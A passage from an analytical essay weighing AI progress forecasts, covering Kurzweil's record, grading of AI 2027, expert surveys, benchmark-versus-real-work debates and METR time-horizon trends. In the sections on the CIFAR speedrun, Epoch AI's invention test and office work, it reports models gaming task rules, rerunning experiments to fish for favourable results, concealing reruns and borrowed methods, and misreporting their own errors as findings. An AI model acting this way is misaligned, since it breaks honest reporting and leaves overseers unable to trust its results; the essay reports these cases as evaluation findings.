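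*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes Kurzweil as saying that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. Taken literally, this includes physical work and the achievements of the greatest scientists and artists. His current definition is narrower. In an email of June 22, 2024, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil defined AGI as an AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He wrote that he had not revised or redefined his prediction, and that matching the best human poets would require more than AGI and might take longer.

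By this definition, AI will have beaten Kurzweil's forecast if such a system exists before 2029, be on time if one first appears during 2029, and be late if none exists by the end of that year. He gives a deadline without a probability, so an AGI in 2027 would also fit his forecast of "by 2029". People who say progress is ahead of Kurzweil have to treat 2029 as his most likely year.

The results in mathematics don't settle whether Kurzweil is right, because his definition of AGI is about breadth. An AI that can solve a Millennium Prize Problem such as Navier–Stokes, which is beyond almost every educated human, isn't AGI in his sense if it can't do some ordinary office task. He also doesn't say how reliably the AI must perform each task, so people may argue in 2029 about whether he was right.

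As of 2026, Kurzweil still predicts AGI by 2029. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises an interview in which he responds to Elon Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026. He expects many things this year that "remind us of AGI" but thinks they won't convince people until perhaps 2027 or 2028. He told BBC Science Focus that 2029 was starting to look conservative. He now seems to treat 2029 more as the latest likely date than as his middle estimate.

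Kurzweil's reasons have held up less well than his date. He wrote in 2001 that fast hardware would not produce intelligence without the right software, which he preferred to get by copying the human brain. He expected robots the size of blood cells to be able to scan a brain from the inside by 2030. He also described computers that would learn to understand language and then read all the world's books and journals, which is close to how companies went on to train language models. If AGI arrives by 2029, it will have come with slower hardware than he forecast and without a scanned brain, so it would support his date more than his law of accelerating returns.

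### The dispute over his record

Estimates of how often Kurzweil has been right range from 7% to 94%. Most concern his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning only a few years away, which brought the total to 86%. He judged 17 partially correct and three wrong.

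Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions, which he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil*. Nine volunteers rated the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, and a separate group did the same on another website. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated the predictions for 2019.

| Graders | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
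| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Separate volunteer group | For 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | Not stated |

Graders have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions for 2009 in the same book because they divide the text differently, and this affects the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer counted this as one false prediction and one true one, although the true one required no foresight.

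Much of the remaining gap comes from how loosely one reads the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also counted his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, because a few such products existed. He claimed that three-dimensional chips were in common use, but Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that forecast they would make up only about 6% of the market outside memory chips, and not until 2015.

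Rennie's best example is a February 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was wrong. If it meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already coming true when he said it, since smartphones and pocket computers had been on sale for years. Some of his successful predictions were also already coming true when he made them. His 1990 book is famous for anticipating the internet, but in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and exchange messages with strangers.

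Kurzweil replies that his critics pick out his failures. One listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest of the 147. He also points out that he gave dates by decade, so an invention that arrives slightly late shouldn't count as a complete miss. Phone apps that translate speech, for instance, were not on sale in early 2009 but were popular by December. This is a fair defence of individual predictions, but it can't explain why neutral volunteers found less than half as many correct predictions as he did.

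Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Most specific predictions about technology ten years ahead fail, so a score of 30% or 40% may be respectable. The proper test would be to compare it with the score of an ordinary engineer who made similar predictions in 1999, but nobody has done this.

Kurzweil's record may be better on software than it is overall. One reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. His predictions of live captions, speech recognition and translation in conversation came true shortly before 2019, and few people in 1999 would have guessed that large neural networks would be in wide use. The five predictions that the 2020 volunteers unanimously judged false were mostly about virtual reality and simulated touch.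 Human-level AI depends mainly on software, so this is some reason to take his 2029 date more seriously than his overall score suggests. But the reader noticed this pattern afterwards, and nobody had set out to test it.

### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over all of its programming in early 2027, then its research, and become far more capable than humans before the year ends. Its authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, grade the scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means real AI progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

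One of its financial predictions illustrates the method. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in October. On the simplest calculation, this step took six months instead of two, or about one-third of the scenario's pace.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. To keep computing from dominating, the authors first averaged the results within each category, and they estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A direct average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median 84%. The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on pace, though some were already true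 when the scenario was published.

Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a run of the authors' model that matched the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their originally published graph, which contained an error.

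In the scenario, AI advances from automating programming to being superhuman over the course of 2027. If the pace stayed at 65%, this would instead happen from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors thought slower growth in computing and staff would delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August their estimate had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Some of the increase may have come from removing old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, because SWE-bench had been one of the slowest results. The difference between the two estimates therefore doesn't reliably show how much the world caught up with the scenario.

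They also listed predictions that had failed. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, AI companies had weaker security than predicted, and a survey showed no growth in the share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones looked right.

The comparison changed again in November, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate to calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario did not reach that speedup until five months later. Speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 takes more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster employees don't create.

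"Five months ahead" applies only to this measure, and the authors did not regrade the whole scenario. But this measure matters more than most of the others, because the second half of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. If the 1.7 is correct, the world could overtake the scenario even after lagging behind it for 18 months. If the true figure is closer to 1.2, the lead probably disappears.

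### How the authors changed their own dates

*AI 2027* has a superhuman programmer arriving in March 2027, but when Lifland, one of its main authors, was working on the scenario, his own median for that milestone was 2030. Progress at 75% of the scenario's speed would therefore still be faster than he expected.

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They define full coding automation as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

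Part of this change came from data. New models had kept up a fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. The rest came from a change of opinion about what the data meant. Kokotajlo had thought that a model would need an 80% time horizon of three years before it could replace a company's programmers, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year.

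In August they added a method that uses uplift instead of time horizons. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise their users' output, and the method assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers' uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

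The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4 in an April survey, which gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. He took some confidence from getting nearly the same answer with three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

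The November update brought the largest shift. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than full coding automation, which at the start of the year Lifland had expected in 2032. The authors' simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

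Forecasters who move their dates both ways are at least responding to evidence, and the authors had said in advance that they would. But a change of about five years within eleven months also means the evidence was so thin that one report could outweigh much of what came before. Kokotajlo had the fastest forecast of the group, yet in August his model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. On this measure, even the forecasters who expected fast progress underestimated it.

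### A survey that was nearly right about 2025

Around the end of 2024, a group called AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 people answered. Most came through social media and a newsletter, half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They were much closer to Kokotajlo's way of thinking than the typical superforecaster was. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

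| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
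| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two starting values appear where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score during the survey. The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. Progress was faster than forecast on OSWorld and Cybench, and slower on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents expected rapid progress, and test scores mostly rose as they expected.

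They did badly on revenue. The survey had given them a starting value based partly on figures that were months old, but this explains only some of the error. Many of them assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. From the correct starting value of $6.4 billion, that would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be chance. This is a small test, but it suggests that accuracy about next year's test scores is little help in deciding whose long-range dates to believe.

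LEAP's experts missed on FrontierMath even though they answered months after the AI Digest group and so knew more. The results differed mainly because LEAP's experts had to forecast further ahead. AI Digest asked about a date a year away, soon after a jump in the best score. LEAP asked about 2030, and its median forecast of 75% would have required gains of only seven to nine points a year after 2025. The best score had risen by 17 points during 2025, so the typical LEAP expert was in effect predicting that progress would slow by about half, but it sped up.

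The AI Digest result is not evidence that its respondents would have foreseen this, because their forecast ended in December 2025, before the steepest part of the rise.

### The 2016 survey

Progress also seemed for a while to be on schedule by an earlier set of forecasts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged the researchers to have been "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the essay milestone had been reached in exactly the predicted year.

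Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and their forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast, and none came late or on time. The researchers had expected five of the nine to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey. They had also given future dates for some things that AI could already do.

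Alexander suspects that researchers partly pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical forecast date moved three years later between them, about half the shift that this habit alone would produce. If he is right, the researchers of 2016 were accurate partly because their usual answers happened to fit the next few years.

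The experts' longer-range forecasts have since failed too. In 2016 their median forecast for when an AI could prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. No AI had done this by 2023, so the forecast could not yet be judged wrong. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem 40 years before the forecast date.

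## The view that the gains are narrower than test scores suggest

People who hold this view accept that AI solved famous problems in mathematics decades before most researchers expected. They point out that most of the forecasts that AI beat were about work a computer can check, such as proofs, programs and test answers. They think forecasts about broader abilities, or about AI's effects on society, have been much more accurate.

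Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. These three computer scientists don't dismiss the technology. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly. The argument for their side of the debate has three premises and a conclusion:

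1. Training mostly rewards AI models for success on tasks that a computer can check.
2. Benchmarks consist of tasks of the same kind.
3. Forecasts of general ability or social effects concern other kinds of work.
4. A benchmark forecast that proved too low is therefore little evidence that the broader forecasts are too low.

### What training rewards

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train language models in fields where such marking is possible. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon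 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The first premise is therefore broadly right, but models may also improve at things that training doesn't directly reward. Todd argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He also thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training techniques still work on tasks that are harder to check, though progress is slower. A computer can test a short program in seconds, while a new training method may need days of experiments and a new drug needs years of clinical trials.

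One experiment shows what a model can do when feedback is almost immediate. Several models each received 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, to try to beat the human record of 1.98 seconds for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record, but Claude Fable cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, with a technique that lowers the images' resolution. Fable also exploited gaps in the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade much of its work to find out how much of its progress was real.

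### Epoch AI's invention test

Epoch AI set models a similar problem with much slower feedback. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the researchers' paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They had to think of a method, program it, run the experiments, analyse the results and try again until they succeeded or gave up.

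The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), helps a model learn more from each mistake. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, a model learns little more from an attempt than whether it succeeded. SDPO also gives the model fuller feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed. The same model then reprocesses its original attempt alongside this feedback and recalculates how probable each token should have been. Training moves the model towards these corrected probabilities without requiring it to generate new attempts.

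Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. In a longer report of the same name, Owen (2026) found that Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

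Both models overstated these results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also presented the methods as new and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. A company that used these models for research would need a person to check every result, which would reduce the benefit.

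OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 before Epoch AI finished the study. Both newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to invent the method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

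This is good evidence that AI could not yet do machine learning research on its own in mid-2026, although it comes from a single task and the standard was a successful published method, which many human researchers would also fail to match. The result fits less well with the argument from checkable tasks, because a computer can measure whether a training method works. But each check was slow, expensive and affected by chance. How well AI does at a task seems to depend on how quickly and cheaply it can find out whether it is right.

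Todd replies that four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks, and that more efficient learning algorithms could do so much sooner. He thinks the search for such algorithms is probably itself a verifiable task, so a discovery could come in as little as a year. Epoch AI tested models on almost exactly this task, and the first results were poor. But Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and say the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

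### Test scores and real work

The second premise is true of most of the tests on which forecasters did worst. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, use problems whose answers a computer can mark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. They add that test designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare models with people, and that companies sometimes train models for a particular test.

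The new proofs show that AI can do more in mathematics than pass tests or repeat what people already know. A problem that has been open for decades has no known answer for a model to memorise, and solving it usually takes a new idea. But formal proofs are also among the easiest kinds of work to check, because a computer can verify every step. The proofs therefore don't show that AI can be equally original where nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one.

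Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested six models on ordinary office work by giving them 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

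An experienced colleague would have noticed the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but the chart it made was too cluttered to be useful. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

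A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the remaining criteria may be the hardest. It is also a poor guide to how much work AI will take over soon. Epoch AI would reject or revise every one of these outputs from an employee, so a model that scores 65% still needs a person to find and fix its errors. Once a model reliably meets the full standard, people can hand the task over. This has already happened with basic charts, which Epoch AI dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt. Real-world use could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly, even if the models improve steadily.

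METR has also begun to test models' judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor said he was not surprised, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

In OpenAI's figures on its own research, published in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), agents did poorly at some work that can be checked. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Programmers can test inference code, so if success depended only on whether work can be checked,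 the agents should have done well at it. The size and complexity of a task evidently matter too.

### Cotra's ten forecasts

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a useful test of this view because they cover several kinds of work. She forecast software time horizons, and by March she considered that forecast too low. She also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored all ten tasks as of August 13, with a lot of help from Fable and Sol.

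| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' experience of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
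| Game design | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a text game as good as the best of its kind | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

She judged that AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought it was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

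The table itself supports that figure only weakly. If her probabilities were right, about five tasks would be done by the end of December, four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. August 13 was 60% of the way from her forecast to that deadline, so a steady pace would have produced three by then. There were four, counting the probable and ambiguous cases, and one extra success could easily be chance.

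The pattern across areas partly supports the narrow view. The largest lead was in the area where results are easiest to check, and Cotra expects a wedding to expose agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment. The journal paper shows the same division within one task. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers. But game design was also slightly ahead, even though designing an enjoyable game requires taste.

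In January, people whose views Cotra respects told her that her forecasts were probably somewhat too optimistic about AI, so an area that is "on track" has moved faster than those people expected. But she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she says also makes them easier for AI. The ten forecasts therefore leave out much of the vaguest work, where progress should be slowest if the narrow view is right.

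### Economic forecasts and institutions

The best example of a broad forecast that held up is the common expectation that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Its success isn't strong evidence that AI's abilities are narrow, because people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress both made this forecast. Todd, who shared the expectation, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In the same article, he predicted that most of the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while".

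It is unclear whether the expert panel's forecast for AI use at work in 2025 was right, but its longer-range forecast can be compared with recent growth. The panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach 18% by the end of 2030. It grew by about 40% in the latest year measured, and five more years at that rate would take it to about 30%. The estimates of past use are too uncertain for much confidence in that rate, but they don't suggest that the panel's forecast is too high.

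The same panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. One panel member thought major systems take longer than four or five years to change radically. Another expected bottlenecks in areas AI hasn't mastered, including many that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up.

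Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example of a bottleneck. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulation and regulatory reform could shorten this delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that in fields where safety is critical, people adopt AI long after it becomes technically capable.

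Slow adoption is not evidence that a model's abilities are narrow, though people who claim one often claim the other. A model with large gaps in its abilities could spread through offices quickly if it was useful for common tasks.

### Whether the gap is growing

Todd thinks the narrow view confuses being worse at something with not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One of his examples is LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in subjects such as philosophy and decision theory. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but thinks they are probably still improving fast. METR's latest results fit this description. The models fell short of people on tasks that needed judgment, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities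 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that they were getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well.

Models have also improved quickly at games that require long-term planning. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. This doesn't yet fulfil Cotra's harder forecast, which was that a model would match a top player's win rate at the sequel. Another Epoch AI test measures whether models learn from practice, which people do constantly at work. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that two Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game. These results weaken the claim that AI is good only at short, self-contained problems. But a computer can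 tell who won a game, so the results are weaker evidence about work that has no score.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large and growing. He compared two estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, one extrapolated from benchmark scores and the other based on data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimate was 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied task lengths more than 110 times those at either company.

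On an exponential trend, even these large ratios amount to a modest delay. If task lengths double every four months, as in METR's original graph, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months. That is close to Todd's estimate of a couple of years. If the ratio stays constant, real work follows the benchmarks after a fixed delay. The crucial question is therefore whether the ratio keeps growing, because the delay would then grow too.

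Naam reports that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks or *AI 2027* would imply. This is the best numerical support for a growing gap, but it covers only four months at one company. The measure may also understate progress, because employees probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. Kapoor and colleagues base their claim partly on an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The experiment shows that there is a gap, but they would need to repeat it, as they plan to, to show that the gap is growing.

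### Which forecasts the argument protects

Even if this argument is right, forecasters were still wrong about mathematics, programming tests and software time horizons, which all involve checkable work. The argument also doesn't easily explain why they underestimated AI companies' revenue, since customers pay for useful work, not test scores. It could explain that only if most of the revenue came from programming and similar work.

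The argument is stronger for forecasts of AGI and full automation. A benchmark forecast concerns one skill, often one that is improving quickly, while AGI by most definitions requires nearly all skills at once, so its date depends on the slowest. The expert panel's rapid scenario also requires several achievements, so superhuman programming in 2027 would not fulfill it without the novels and cancer cures it also includes. A forecaster could have been 28 years too late about a Millennium Prize Problem and still be right about when AI will be able to do every job.

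Whether this view supports forecasts that put AGI in the 2040s depends on how far AI progress on hard-to-check work lags behind progress on work that is easy to check. If the lag stays at about two years, those forecasts are probably still far too late, because two years makes little difference to a date that distant. If the lag keeps growing, they could be right even though the same people were badly wrong about mathematics.

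## What public data show about the pace of progress

People can agree on every published test score and still disagree about whether AI progress has sped up. Some see a recent acceleration, while others see the same exponential growth as before. Outsiders can check this part of the dispute better than most other parts, because METR, Epoch AI and other groups publish results for the main models that companies release.

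### Why steady growth feels like acceleration

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every seven months. It rises by one hour in the first seven months, but by 16 hours between months 28 and 35. Someone who counts the hours added will think progress has become much faster, although the doubling time hasn't changed. Useful abilities can also seem to arrive suddenly. A programmer will hardly notice when a model's limit rises from two minutes to four, but a rise from four hours to eight means the model can take on a full day's work.

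On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its slope is the number of doublings per year. When researchers ask whether progress has accelerated, they usually mean whether this line has become steeper.

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Doubling every 7 months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, and doubling every 3.6 months gives 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. On a logarithmic plot, the second line is only about twice as steep as the first, but after two years the slower quantity is about 11 times its starting value and the faster one is about 100 times.

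### How METR's doubling time has changed

METR's time horizon is the measure people most often cite in this dispute. It is based on tasks that each have written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR usually collects about four human attempts per task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people attempting the tasks know little or nothing about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could finish in two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

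METR then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and p is the model's chance of success. Stronger models have a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR's calculation of time horizons doesn't use the models' release dates, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They also found that a model's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A 50% time horizon therefore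 means roughly that the model can do half of the tasks of that length, not that it has a 50% chance of success on each one.

Their main criticism is that multiplying a task's human time by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for models as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it can't explain the rapid growth since those models. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's.

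METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its collection of tasks and recalculated, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. The last column below converts its revised doubling times into yearly growth:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
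|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth speeds up on both the original and revised tasks, so the revision didn't create the acceleration. It did make the acceleration look larger, by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Whether the larger acceleration is more accurate depends on which tasks are better. METR considers the revised tasks an improvement but says they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Some news reports attribute a doubling time of four months to METR's original graph, but that figure matches the revised estimate for models since 2023.

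In November 2026 METR published results on new and harder tasks. It estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. That is faster growth than in 2019–2023, but no faster than the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable. Still, METR's doubling times show no sign that public models sped up a second time during 2026.

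Public data also do not show the slowdown that some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning. Companies spent little on it at first, so they could increase spending very quickly, but not once it made up a sizeable share of their computing. The post predicts that time horizons will return to doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027. Even if the speed-up is temporary, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make time horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, putting them two years ahead of it.

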